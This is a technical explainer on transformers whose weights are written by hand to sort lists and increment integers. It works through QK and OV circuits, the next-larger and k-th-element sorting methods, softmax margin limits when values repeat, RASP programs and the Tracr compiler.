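# Transformers built by hand to sort lists and add one, compared with trained ones

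## What is inside a small transformer, and what do the two tasks ask of it?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, digits, whole numbers) and, at each position, gives a score to every token that might come next or belong there. Today's large language models are transformers. The ones in this report are tiny, mostly with one or two layers and a vocabulary of a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. What a transformer does depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. These are normally set by training, in which an optimiser starts from random values and adjusts them over thousands of batches of examples to reduce errors. In a hand-built transformer, a person writes the weights in directly, which people have done for tasks as simple as sorting a list or adding one to an integer.

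Even when a person can write down weights that solve a task, training has no general reason to find the same solution. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with what small trained models learn. The theories were much better at predicting that a task is hard than at predicting that it is easy. Predictions that a task is easy tend to rest on handcrafted weights, which training may never reach. On Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones, the trained models failed to fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation rather than to the limits of the architecture.

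There may also be more than one trained solution. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer sorters from different random starting weights and got two distinct mechanisms.

### One input, step by step

The blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a model small enough to work through on paper. The model is meant to continue the sequence aabaabaab and so on, with a context window of five tokens. It has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layers (MLPs), so it is an attention-only transformer. Given the input aabaa, it should predict b.

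The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. Here the vectors have eight entries. Five mark the position, two mark the token, and the eighth starts empty, so the last a in aabaa becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). This is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. People who build transformers by hand tend to use it as memory. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* builds on Ben Newhouse's hand-built addition model, in which some entries hold the token and the rest are free storage.

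The next component, the attention head, is the only kind that moves information between positions. It multiplies each residual vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score from one position to another is the dot product of the first position's query with the second position's key. In the example, the key is the position marker, and the query has 1024 in the slots for the current position and the one before it. The scores from the fifth position are therefore 0, 0, 0, 1024, 1024. The standard definition, given in full in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), also divides scores by the square root of the key's length, but this makes no difference with numbers this large. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The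 two equal, very large scores get weights of 0.5 each, and the others get practically zero.

The head averages the values with those weights. In this model a has the value +1 and b has −1, so the average is 1 after aa and 0 after ab or ba. A fourth matrix, W_O, and a constant turn an average of 1 into 1024 in b's slot and an average of 0 into 1024 in a's slot, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. If the model had an MLP, it would act here. Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into one logit, an unnormalised score, for each token in the vocabulary. For aabaa the logits are 1 for a and 1024 for b, so the model outputs b.

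The stray 1 for `a` comes from the current token's embedding, which is still in the residual stream. It biases the model slightly towards repeating that token. The author chose 1024 to outweigh this bias.

### Reading the weights as tables

Individual weights are hard to interpret because the entries of a residual vector usually have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues get round this by multiplying matrices together until both ends of the product are tokens. Write tᵢ for the token at position i, as a column of zeros with a single 1, and Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight from position i to position j. Leaving out constants and positions, the logits of a one-layer, one-head, attention-only transformer at position i are

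W_U W_E tᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ

where W_E is the embedding matrix. With more heads, the second term appears once per head. The attention weights come from a softmax over the scores tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E tⱼ. Three square tables, each with one row and one column per token, therefore describe the model.

| Name | Formula | Row | Column | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | W_U W_E | output token | current token | logit from the current token alone, through no head and no MLP |
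| QK circuit | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E | query token | key token | attention score |
| OV circuit | W_U W_O W_V W_E | output token | attended token | logit if the head attends fully to that token |

These formulas treat vectors as columns. Some of the sorting literature treats them as rows, including *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025). Its QK circuit has the same orientation as the one above, but its OV circuit is transposed, so the rows correspond to attended tokens.

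Suppose the vocabulary is just 0, 1 and 2, and the model should output the largest number so far. Let every row of the QK circuit be (0, 3, 6), let the OV circuit have 10 along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and let the direct path have 1 along its diagonal. If the list is 2, 0, 1, the last token is 1, so the QK row for query 1 gives the scores, which are 6, 0 and 3 in list order. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.950, 0.002 and 0.047. Each attended token adds ten times its weight to its own logit, so the head adds 0.02 to the logit for 0, 0.47 to the logit for 1 and 9.50 to the logit for 2. The direct path adds 1 to the logit for 1, the current token. The final logits are 0.02, 1.47 and 9.50, so the model outputs 2.

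An OV circuit like this one, with its largest entries on the diagonal, copies whatever the head attends to. The QK rows are identical because the current token doesn't affect which number is largest. In a sorter that writes its answer one number at a time, the rows usually have to differ because the next number depends on the previous one.

QK scores are comparable only within a row, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. The scores can also depend on position. In the aabaa model, the queries and keys carry only position, so the token-to-token QK circuit is entirely zero, and anyone who looked only at that table would wrongly conclude that the head isn't selective. Adding the positional embeddings to W_E before multiplying fixes this. Many trained models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it. Elhage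 and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

### Masks and MLPs

A causal transformer masks later positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the output at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. This lets the model generate an answer one token at a time, with each new token added to the input. Bidirectional attention has no such mask, so every position can use the whole sequence.

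An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix W_out and adds the result to the residual vector. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The nonlinearity matters because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the logits of an attention-only transformer are a linear function of the tokens when the attention weights are held fixed. Contributions from different tokens then simply add, which rules out some simple functions. For example, adding a carry c to a binary digit b gives the digit 1 exactly when b and c differ. Suppose a head attends equally to the tokens for b and c, whatever their values. The logit for 1 minus the logit for 0 then has the form f(b) + g(c), which must be positive for the pairs (0, 1)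 and (1, 0) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights can achieve this, because the values for the two positive cases and the values for the two negative cases have the same sum, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1).

An MLP can compute the XOR of b and c with two neurons. If the head delivers the average s = (b + c)/2, then 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − ½) is 1 when s is ½, and 0 when s is 0 or 1. Without an MLP, a single head can compute XOR only if its attention weights depend on the tokens.

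An MLP makes the model harder to interpret because it splits the OV circuit in two. W_in W_O W_V W_E maps the attended token to the neurons' inputs, and W_U W_out maps the neurons' outputs to the logits. Because of the nonlinearity between them, the two parts can't be combined into a single matrix. In a one-layer model, the QK circuit is unchanged.

### What sorting asks for

In the usual format, the model receives the unsorted list, a separator token, and then the sorted list, as in 8 3 5 | 3 5 8. Training counts only the outputs that predict the sorted list. The model should output 3 at the separator, 5 at the 3 that follows, and 8 at the 5 after that. Alternatively, a bidirectional model can output the whole sorted list at once, with the smallest value at the first input position, the second smallest at the second, and so on. Qi and Zhong tried both formats at a machine-learning bootcamp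 in January 2023.

| Study | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and Zhong, causal with repeats | ten numbers from 0 to 9 | one at a time |
| Qi and Zhong, causal without repeats | ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14 | one at a time |
| Qi and Zhong, bidirectional | one to ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | all at once |
| Urdshals and Urdshals, baseline | ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50 | one at a time |
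| Gatmiry and colleagues, most runs | 16 distinct numbers from 1 to N, tested on lists of 2 to N | one at a time |

If the values in the list are distinct, the list and the last number written determine the next number, which is the smallest value in the list greater than the last one. If values can repeat, the next number may equal the last, so the model also needs to know how many copies of that number it has already written.

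The gap, meaning the difference between two neighbouring values in the sorted list, also matters. For K distinct numbers drawn at random from N consecutive integers, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The baseline lists of Urdshals and Urdshals have an average gap of about 4.7, and doubling the list length to 20 reduces it to about 2.5. When K equals N, every gap is 1. Testing a model on longer lists with the same vocabulary therefore also tests it on more closely spaced values, and it may fail for either reason.

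Sorting, by contrast, does not depend on the order of the input. A one-layer model without positional embeddings treats the list as unordered, which does no harm when the values are distinct. Gatmiry and colleagues leave out positional embeddings so that position cannot make the model depend on the list length used in training.

### What adding one asks for

What adding one requires of the model depends on how the number is written. If each whole number is a single token, the model needs only a lookup table from the current token to the next, and no attention. (The sequence ababab was rejected for the aabaa model for the same reason, because the current token alone determines the next one.) Such a model can only handle numbers in its vocabulary.

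If the number is a string of digits, the model needs to know each digit's position, since 12 and 21 contain the same tokens. With the digits numbered d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on from the lowest, each new digit is (dᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, where cᵢ is the carry into that digit. The carry starts at c₀ = 1 and continues past a digit only if that digit is 9, so it reaches digit i only if all the lower digits are 9. With random digits, this happens with probability 10⁻ⁱ. A carry into the fourth digit therefore occurs once in a thousand examples, and a model can score very well on random numbers without handling long carries. The answer can also be one digit longer than the input, as when 999 becomes 1000.

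Digits can run highest first, as people write them, or lowest first, so that 1299 becomes 9921 and the answer, 1300, becomes 0031. Lowest first is easier for a model that writes one digit at a time, because the carry into each digit depends only on the previous digit and the carry into that one. With the highest digit first, the model has to write the leading digit before it has worked out the rest, and the leading digit can depend on the last one. For example, 8998 gives 8999, but 8999 gives 9000.

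Researchers have published far less on trained models that add one than on trained sorters, and much of the evidence on digit order comes from adding two numbers, where carries can start at any digit. When adding one, they start only at the lowest. According to *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), earlier work found that models need fewer examples to learn addition when the output digits are reversed. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports tests on additions with up to 20 carries in a row. Models that wrote the lowest digit first stayed nearly perfect, while those that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80% accuracy at 20 carries. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) splits addition further, using one task for computing digit sums without carries and another for finding where the carries occur.

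### Why build one by hand

One reason to set a transformer's weights by hand is to prove that the architecture can express a solution, even if every training run fails to find it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys many such results and finds that they rest on quite different assumptions, so a construction for one idealised transformer may not work for another. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives explicit weights with which a one-layer, two-head transformer adds two long integers, provided that related digits share a position label. It reports that the attention patterns in this construction are strikingly similar to those in a trained model.

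Others build transformers by hand to learn how they work. One person built the aabaa model to understand what queries and keys are for. Anthropic published exercises in which readers write out the weights of attention heads to check that they understand the mechanism down to individual parameters.

A hand-built model can also test methods for interpreting networks, because its mechanism is already known. If a method cannot recover that mechanism, its results on trained networks deserve less trust. It is riskier to assume that a trained network works the same way as a hand-built one. A commenter on the forum post *Teaser*, which is about hard-coding transformers for small language tasks, describes writing weights by hand for a network that had to navigate a grid. Gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm for the same problem. The commenter had needed only the best action to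 score highest, by any margin, while the training loss rewarded wider margins between actions.

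## How can a single attention head sort a list?

Qi and Zhong describe two sorting methods that need only one attention head and no MLP. Both are simple enough for a person to write out the weights, and Qi and Zhong also found both in models they trained. In the next-larger method, the head attends to the smallest value in the list that is larger than the last number written, copies it, and repeats. In the k-th-element method, the head computes the k-th sorted value from the whole list, without using the earlier outputs.

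### The next-larger method

Take the causal format, and let the vocabulary be the numbers 0 to 9 and the separator. For a query token q and a key token t, set the attention score to

- −βt if t is greater than q
- −100 if t is less than or equal to q

where β, the slope, is a positive number small enough to keep every −βt well above −100. The −100 then blocks every value up to and including the last one written. (Steeper slopes and larger vocabularies may need a lower blocking score.) Among the remaining values, the smallest has the highest score, and the score drops by β for each step up. As a query, the separator counts as −1, so every number is above it. As a key, it always scores −100. The OV circuit copies: it has 10 on the diagonal for each number and 0 elsewhere.

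These tables are easy to turn into weights if the embeddings are one-hot, meaning that each token has its own entry in the residual stream. W_E, W_U, W_K and W_V can then all be identity matrices. W_Q is the transpose of the QK table, and W_O is the OV table.

With a slope of 1 and the list [7, 2, 5], the model goes through these steps:

| Last token | Scores for 7, 2, 5 | Attention to 7, 2, 5 | Logits for 7, 2, 5 | Output |
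|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | −7, −2, −5 | 0.006, 0.946, 0.047 | 0.06, 9.46, 0.47 | 2 |
| 2 | −7, −100, −5 | 0.119, 0.000, 0.881 | 1.19, 1.00, 8.81 | 5 |
| 5 | −7, −100, −100 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 10.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 7 |

The numbers already written are also keys, but none of them is greater than the last one, so they all score −100. Once the 7 is written, every key scores −100 and the head would attend equally to all of them, but the list is already complete.

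The two logits of 1.00 come from the direct path. With one-hot embeddings, W_U W_E is the identity matrix, so the current token adds 1 to its own logit. This favors a wrong answer, because in a list of distinct values the last number written can never come next. Elhage and colleagues point out that every transformer's equations include a direct-path term, so anyone who sets weights by hand has to account for it.

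Here the 10s in the OV circuit outweigh the direct path, but they might not if the attention were spread more thinly. With a slope of 0.01 and 20 consecutive values remaining in a larger vocabulary, the correct value gets about 5.5% of the attention and a logit of 0.55. This is less than the direct path gives the last number, so the model repeats that number instead. When n values remain, the correct one gets at least 1/n of the attention, so an OV diagonal greater than n prevents this. Doubling the width of the residual stream also works if tokens are embedded in one half and logits are read from the other, because the direct path is then zero.

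Apart from this, any positive slope works, provided that the blocking score is far enough below the others that blocked values get practically no attention. Let m be the smallest list value above q, and t any other list value above q. The head's attention to m is e^(β(t − m)) times its attention to t, and this factor is always greater than 1. Since the values are distinct and the embeddings one-hot, each value's logit from the head is 10 times its attention weight, so m has the highest logit. With a slope of 0.1, the logits for 5 and 7 after the 2 are 5.50 and 4.50, and the model still outputs 5.

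The slope does affect how much more attention the correct value gets than the others. Urdshals and Urdshals give the example of a sorted list that contains 10, 12 and 15. When the last number is 10, the scores for 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope, so the margin depends on the gap above the correct answer, 12, rather than the gap below it. In the worst case, all the gaps are 1, and the values above the last number have attention weights in the proportions 1, e^(−β), e^(−2β) and so on, where β is the slope. The correct value then gets at least 1 − e^(−β) of the attention, or 63% for a slope of 1, however long the list is.

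### Fewer dimensions than numbers

One-hot embeddings need as many dimensions as there are tokens. In a narrower embedding, the tokens' vectors overlap, so copying one value also raises the logits of others.

An extreme case is an OV circuit that passes on just two numbers. Let each token t have the value vector (t, 1), and let the unembedding vector for output u be (2u, −u²). If the head's average of the attended values is x̄, the logit for u is 2ux̄ − u², which equals x̄² − (u − x̄)². The highest logit therefore belongs to the whole number nearest to x̄. (This ignores the direct path.)

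After the 2 in [7, 2, 5], a slope of 0.1 gives 5 an attention weight of 0.55 and 7 a weight of 0.45. Their weighted average is 5.90, so the model outputs 6, which isn't in the list. To output 5, the average must be below 5.5, so 5 needs more than three quarters of the attention. Its score must then be more than ln 3, or about 1.10, above the score for 7, whereas with one-hot embeddings any higher score was enough.

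This circuit works for every list of distinct values when its slope β is greater than the same number, ln 3. Let r = e^(−β). The average stays within ½ of the correct value m exactly when the sum of (2j − 1)rʲ is less than 1, where j runs over the distances from m to the larger values in the list. Every term is positive, so an unbroken run of consecutive values is the hardest case. For an endless run, the sum is r(1 + r)/(1 − r)², which is less than 1 when r is less than ⅓, that is, when β is greater than ln 3.

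Two designs in *The Art of Transformer Programming* (Leviathan, 2022) show that the QK circuit is harder to compress. One finds the minimum of a list and needs only three dimensions. The tokens lie in order along a half circle, and the query always points towards the same end, so the smallest token has the largest dot product with it. This works reliably for vocabularies of tens of thousands of numbers. A sorter must also skip the numbers it has already written, so its query has to change at each step. Leviathan's sorter for distinct numbers has six dimensions and works for up to 28 numbers.

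In this version, Leviathan places the numbers on a line so that the smaller ones are always too far away, with no block of −100s. The points are p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1, p₂ = 1.5, p₃ = 1.75 and so on, with each step half as long as the one before. The query for number i is a second point, a quarter of the way from pᵢ₊₁ to pᵢ₊₂. Taking the distance between those two points as one unit, the query is 0.25 units from pᵢ₊₁ and 0.75 units from pᵢ₊₂. All the later points are less than 1.75 units away, because the steps keep halving. But pᵢ, the number just written, is 2.25 units away, and smaller numbers are further still. The query is therefore always nearest to the next larger number in the list.

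Leviathan then bends the line into an arc, so that the nearest point has the largest dot product with the query. Three dimensions hold the points and three hold the queries. Two would be enough for an arc, but the third makes the design work with layer normalisation. A factor of 10²⁰ in the query weights puts practically all the attention on the nearest point, and another in the value weights makes the head's output much larger than the signal from the direct path. The separator is the number 0, so it needs no special row.

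The drawback is that this method needs high precision. With 28 numbers, the last step is only 2⁻²⁶, about 0.000000015, before Leviathan stretches the line to fit the arc. Leviathan leaves a sorter for vocabularies of around 1,000 numbers as an exercise for the reader, so the limit comes from the halving rather than from sorting itself.

Narrow embeddings may also make a solution harder to learn. Gatmiry and colleagues reason that a wider embedding has more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so its query-key products can put the candidates in order with smaller vectors. Training starts from small weights, so it should reach such a solution more easily.

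### Why repeated values break the method

Given [4, 4, 7], the next-larger method writes 4 and then 7, because after writing 4 it blocks every value up to and including 4. Unblocking equal values would not help, because the head would then attend to the 4s forever.

Gatmiry and colleagues state that a single attention layer cannot sort lists with repeats unless it has positional encodings. For example, suppose the model has written 3 for the list [3, 3, 3, 5], and 3, 3 for the list [3, 3, 5]. In both cases, the context consists of four 3s, one 5 and the separator, and the last token is 3. Without positional encodings, a one-layer model's output depends only on the token counts and the last token, so it must be the same in both cases, no matter how many heads or MLP neurons the model has. But the correct next token is 3 for the first list and 5 for the second.

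This example relies on the lists having different lengths. If all lists have the same length, the token counts in the context determine the next number, but the next-larger tables don't use those counts.

Repeats also cause errors in the first number the model writes. If a list has one 4 and nine 5s, and the slope is 1, each 5 gets less attention than the 4 at the separator, but all nine add to the same logit. The 4 gets 23% of the attention and a logit of 2.32, while the 5s together get 77% and a logit of 7.68, so the model writes 5 first instead of 4.

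In general, suppose that the correct value has score a₁ and that there are n copies of a competing value, each with score a₂. The correct value gets more attention than all the copies together only if

e^(a₁) > n·e^(a₂), or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

Gatmiry and colleagues derive this condition for the related task of finding a list's minimum. In the next-larger method, the difference in scores is the slope times the gap, so the slope must exceed ln 9, or about 2.20, for a 4 to outweigh nine 5s. A steeper slope only raises the number of 5s needed to outweigh the 4. With a slope of 5, 149 copies are enough.

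The same logarithm appears whenever a softmax has to single out one token. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token needs a score about ln N above the average of the others to get half of the attention among N tokens. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that if each of N competing keys scores at least ln(N/ε) below the target, together they get at most a share ε of the attention. For nine competitors and a share of 1%, the margin is ln 900, or about 6.8. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, softmax attention spreads out completely as the input grows.

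Distinct whole numbers avoid this because each additional wrong number is further from the correct value and scores lower. The drawback is that the range of scores grows with the vocabulary. At a fixed slope, 1,000 numbers need a range about 100 times as wide as 10 numbers do.

Qi and Zhong suggest using positions to repair the method. When the model is about to write output k of a list of length n, counting from 0, it has n − k places left to fill. If at least n − k list values are greater than t, the number it has just written, it writes the smallest of them next. Otherwise, it writes t again. For [3, 3, 5], after the first 3 there are two places left and only one greater value, so the model writes 3 again. After the second 3, there is one place left and one greater value, so it writes 5.

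They also write the rule as logits. For a large constant C, the logit for a value v above t is C times the number of list values that are at least v, plus v. For a value up to t, it is C(n − k) + v. In the example, the values 3, 4 and 5 first get 2C + 3, C + 4 and C + 5, so 3 wins. One step later they get C + 3, C + 4 and C + 5, so 5 wins. The added v breaks ties between values with equal counts, such as 4 and 5, in favour of the one in the list.

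### The k-th-element method

The second method needs no repair. Let the list be a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ in any order, and count sorted positions from 0. For each possible output x, define

Fₖ(x) = Σᵢ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + ½)x

The x that maximises this function is the k-th value of the sorted list. For k = 0 it is the minimum, and for k = n − 1 the maximum.

The proof uses only the slope of Fₖ. As x increases, the term min(0, aᵢ − x) stays at 0 until x reaches aᵢ, then falls by 1 per unit. Between list values, the slope of Fₖ is therefore k + ½ minus the number of list values below x. Let s be the k-th sorted value. If x is less than s, at most k list values are below x, so the slope is at least ½. If x is greater than s, at least k + 1 list values are below x (s and the k values before it in sorted order), so the slope is at most −½. Fₖ therefore rises until s and falls after it, so s is its only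 maximum.

The argument still works when values repeat, because each copy counts separately. The ½ prevents ties. With k alone, the function would be flat between the (k − 1)-th and k-th values, and with k + 1 it would be flat between the k-th and (k + 1)-th.

For the list [1, 4, 4] and a vocabulary of 0 to 5, the function has these values:

| k | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | Output |
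|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |

For example, when x = 5, the 1 contributes −4 and each 4 contributes −1, so the sum is −6. With k = 2, the second term adds 12.5, which gives 6.5.

The formula is closely related to one from statistics. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, start from a simple minimisation problem whose solution is a quantile of a sample, such as its median. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, defines the quantile at level τ as the x that minimises the sum of ρ(aᵢ − x), where ρ(u) is τu if u is positive or zero and (τ − 1)u if u is negative. Since ρ(u) equals τu − min(0, u), the sum is a constant minus Σᵢ min(0, aᵢ − x) minus τnx. Setting τ to (k + ½)/n turns the minimisation into the maximisation of Fₖ. Arellano mentions that finding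 a quantile this way avoids sorting the observations, which has computational advantages. A transformer needs no extra step for the optimisation, because it already picks the highest logit.

One head can compute all the logits Fₖ(0), Fₖ(1), … at once, up to a positive factor. The construction uses the bidirectional format, with a start token before the list. For each list token a, the OV circuit adds min(0, a − x) to the logit of every output x, rather than copying the token. For the start token, it adds x to that logit. To get the right total, the head must attend equally to every list token, and k + ½ times as much to the start token as to each list token.

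A query that depends only on position can easily do this. Every list token gets a score of 0, and the start token gets a score of ln(k + ½), which is −0.69 for k = 0, 0.41 for k = 1 and 0.92 for k = 2. Any end or padding tokens need very low scores. For [1, 4, 4] and k = 1, the softmax gives each list token 0.222 of the attention and the start token 0.333. The logits are the middle row of the table divided by 4.5, so 4 still has the highest logit.

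In general, the divisor is n + k + ½. It depends on the length of the list, but it divides every logit equally, so it can't change which one is highest. The scores depend only on k. The same weights therefore work for lists of any length, as long as the model has embeddings for enough positions.

The guaranteed margin shrinks as the list gets longer. The correct value of Fₖ leads every other whole number by at least ½ before division, but after division the lead can be as low as 1/(4n − 1), at the last position. In the example, it is (7 − 6.5)/5.5 = 1/11. The direct path adds 1 to the logit of the input token at that position, which could be any value in the list. Multiplying the whole OV circuit by more than 4n − 1 is always enough to overcome this. For ten numbers, that means a factor above 39, compared with about 10 for the next-larger method.

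### What each method needs

| | Next-larger | Next-larger with Qi and Zhong's repair | k-th-element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles repeats | no | yes | yes |
| Uses the last number written | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the output's position | no | yes | yes |
| Uses the length of the list | no | yes | no |

For distinct values, the next-larger method needs the least information. It doesn't use positions, so it isn't tied to a particular list length. However, each step depends on the previous number being correct. If the model starts sorting [7, 2, 5] by writing 5, it writes 7 next and never writes 2. In the k-th-element method, a mistake at one position doesn't affect the others, and the model can compute every position at once.

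The next-larger method uses a steep slope to concentrate attention on one token, which becomes difficult when there are many copies of a competitor. The k-th-element method instead needs even attention across the list, so copies and the spreading of softmax on long inputs don't interfere with it. But it relies on small differences between logits, which shrink as the list grows. For 1,000 numbers, the smallest of these differences is 1/3999 of the OV circuit's scale.

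The k-th-element method also works in the causal format, but it needs an adjustment because the keys now include the numbers already written. For [1, 4, 4] and k = 1, the context is 1, 4, 4 plus the 1 already written, which sorts to 1, 1, 4, 4. The value at position 1 is therefore 1 instead of the correct 4. One solution is to add positions to the keys so that the head can ignore the written numbers. Another is to count them and replace k + ½ with 2k + ½, since each of the k written numbers appears twice and the next number is at position 2k.

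Neither method uses the order of the input list, which makes sorting easier for one head than checking whether a list is already sorted. If the list consists of bits, the k-th-element method outputs 1 exactly when the list has at most k zeros, so a single head can sort bit strings of any length. Van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order*, prove that a one-layer transformer with one head can't check whether a bit string is sorted, even with an MLP after the head. The proof assumes that the model's width and weights stay the same as the strings get longer. With one head, the decision depends on a fixed number of linear inequalities in the bits, but the number needed to separate sorted from unsorted strings grows without limit. Two heads are enough, because one can find the last 0 and the other the first 1, and the MLP can check whether that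 0 comes right before that 1.

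## How do compiled programs and standard architectures sort?

The next-larger and k-th-element methods both start from a place in the output and find the value that belongs there. A transformer can instead find where each item belongs and move it there. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote this method as a short program in RASP, a language they designed to mirror what transformers can do.

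### The RASP language

A RASP program works on sequences that are all as long as the input. It starts with two of them: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds new sequences with a few operations, each of which corresponds to part of a transformer:

- Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences, treat each position separately, as an MLP does.
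- `select` compares every position with every other position and records which pairs meet a condition. The resulting table of trues and falses corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages a sequence over the selected positions, as a head averages values.
- `selector_width` counts how many positions each position has selected.

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions.

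### Sorting by counting

Leaving out some options, the sorting program comes down to four lines:

```
before = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
         (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
rank   = selector_width(before)
move   = select(rank, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

For each item, the first line selects the items that belong before it, meaning all smaller items and any equal items that come earlier in the input. The second line counts these items, which gives the item's rank. The third line selects, for each output position, the item whose rank equals that position, and the fourth copies the item there.

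For the list [5, 2, 5, 1], the first two lines give these ranks:

| Position | Item | Items that belong before it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | first 5, 2, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 0 |

Position 0 then fetches the 1, position 1 the 2, position 2 the first 5 and position 3 the second 5, so the output is 1, 2, 5, 5. Without the tie-break, both 5s would have rank 2. Position 2 would average them and still output 5, but position 3 would have nothing to select and would output the default value, 0.

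The same ordering is useful for other tasks. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Thinking Like Transformers*, presents a Python version of RASP and finds a list's minimum by fetching the item with rank 0. Weiss and colleagues use their full sorting function, which can order one sequence by the values of another, to list tokens by frequency.

Attention computes averages rather than totals, but putting a start token before the list lets a single head count. If the head attends equally to the start token and the w selected items, and the value is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1/(w + 1). In the example, the four averages are 1/3, 1/2, 1/4 and 1. An MLP converts each average x into a count by computing 1/x − 1. Without a start token, Weiss and colleagues need a second head.

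On long lists, the averages get very close together. Counts of 98 and 99 give averages of 1/99 and 1/100, which differ by about 0.0001, so the MLP needs a steeper response to tell them apart. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which defines a restricted version of RASP, the weights for this operation must grow linearly with the sequence length.

The program needs two layers with one head each. The first head and the MLP after it compute the ranks, and the second head moves the items. Weiss and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the transformer size the task requires. To test it, they trained transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100. Models of the predicted size averaged 99.8% accuracy, but models with one layer averaged 99.0%, and one-layer models with two heads and a wider embedding reached 99.9%.

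Attention in the one-layer models was fairly uniform, so Weiss and colleagues infer that the models use a kind of bucket sort. One head can count how often each token appears, and each position can work out its output from the counts. For example, if the list has one 1, one 2 and two 5s, position 2 (counting from 0) must hold a 5. This method relies on a small, fixed alphabet, whereas the RASP program places no limit on the alphabet's size.

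Weiss and colleagues also use the program to argue that forms of attention that reduce computation by comparing fewer pairs of positions lose some ability. They reason that sorting n items takes at least on the order of n log n operations. That bound applies only to sorting by comparison. Bucket sort avoids it because it never compares two items, so the argument provides little evidence about tasks with a small alphabet.

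### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues work out which heads and layers a program needs, but they do not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that does. Tracr represents the program as a graph, with one node for each operation, and lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. Tracr then turns each node into an MLP or an attention head, arranges these components in layers so that each one comes after those it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

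Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and uses the same subspace in every layer. By default it uses a one-hot code, so a rank of 2 in a list of four items is (0, 0, 1, 0). It can also store a variable as a single number along one dimension, which suits averages.

MLPs with one-hot inputs and outputs work as lookup tables. If the input is a number, the first layer places it in a bucket around one of its possible values, and the second layer gives the right output for that bucket. *The Transformer Cookbook* collects building blocks of this kind from many papers, with numpy code for each.

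Tracr gives each selected pair an attention score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. A selected token then gets e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as much attention as an unselected one, so the head in effect splits its attention equally among the selected tokens. Before the multiplication, the start token's score is 1 if the head should always include it, as counting requires, or ½ if the head should attend to it only when no other token is selected. The head needs this fallback because softmax weights always add up to one, so it must always attend to something.

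Tracr can't compile the first line of the sorting program as it stands, because one head can't in general combine two conditions with "or". Suppose a head's score is the sum of a part that depends on the two values and a part that depends on the two positions. The head must attend equally to all smaller items, whether they come earlier or later, so the position part must be the same for earlier and later positions. But then the head can't tell an earlier copy of the same value from a later one. Lindner and colleagues prove a more general version of this.

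Their basic sorter leaves out the tie-break, so it accepts only distinct values. For lists with repeats, an MLP first adds a small multiple of the position to each value. Adding a quarter of the position turns [5, 2, 5, 1] into 5, 2.25, 5.5 and 1.75, which are all different and rank correctly. The MLP has to act before the first comparison, so the model needs an extra layer whose attention does nothing. Adding the position also makes the one-hot code much wider. With 10 possible values and 10 positions, there are 100 possible sums, and each needs its own dimension.

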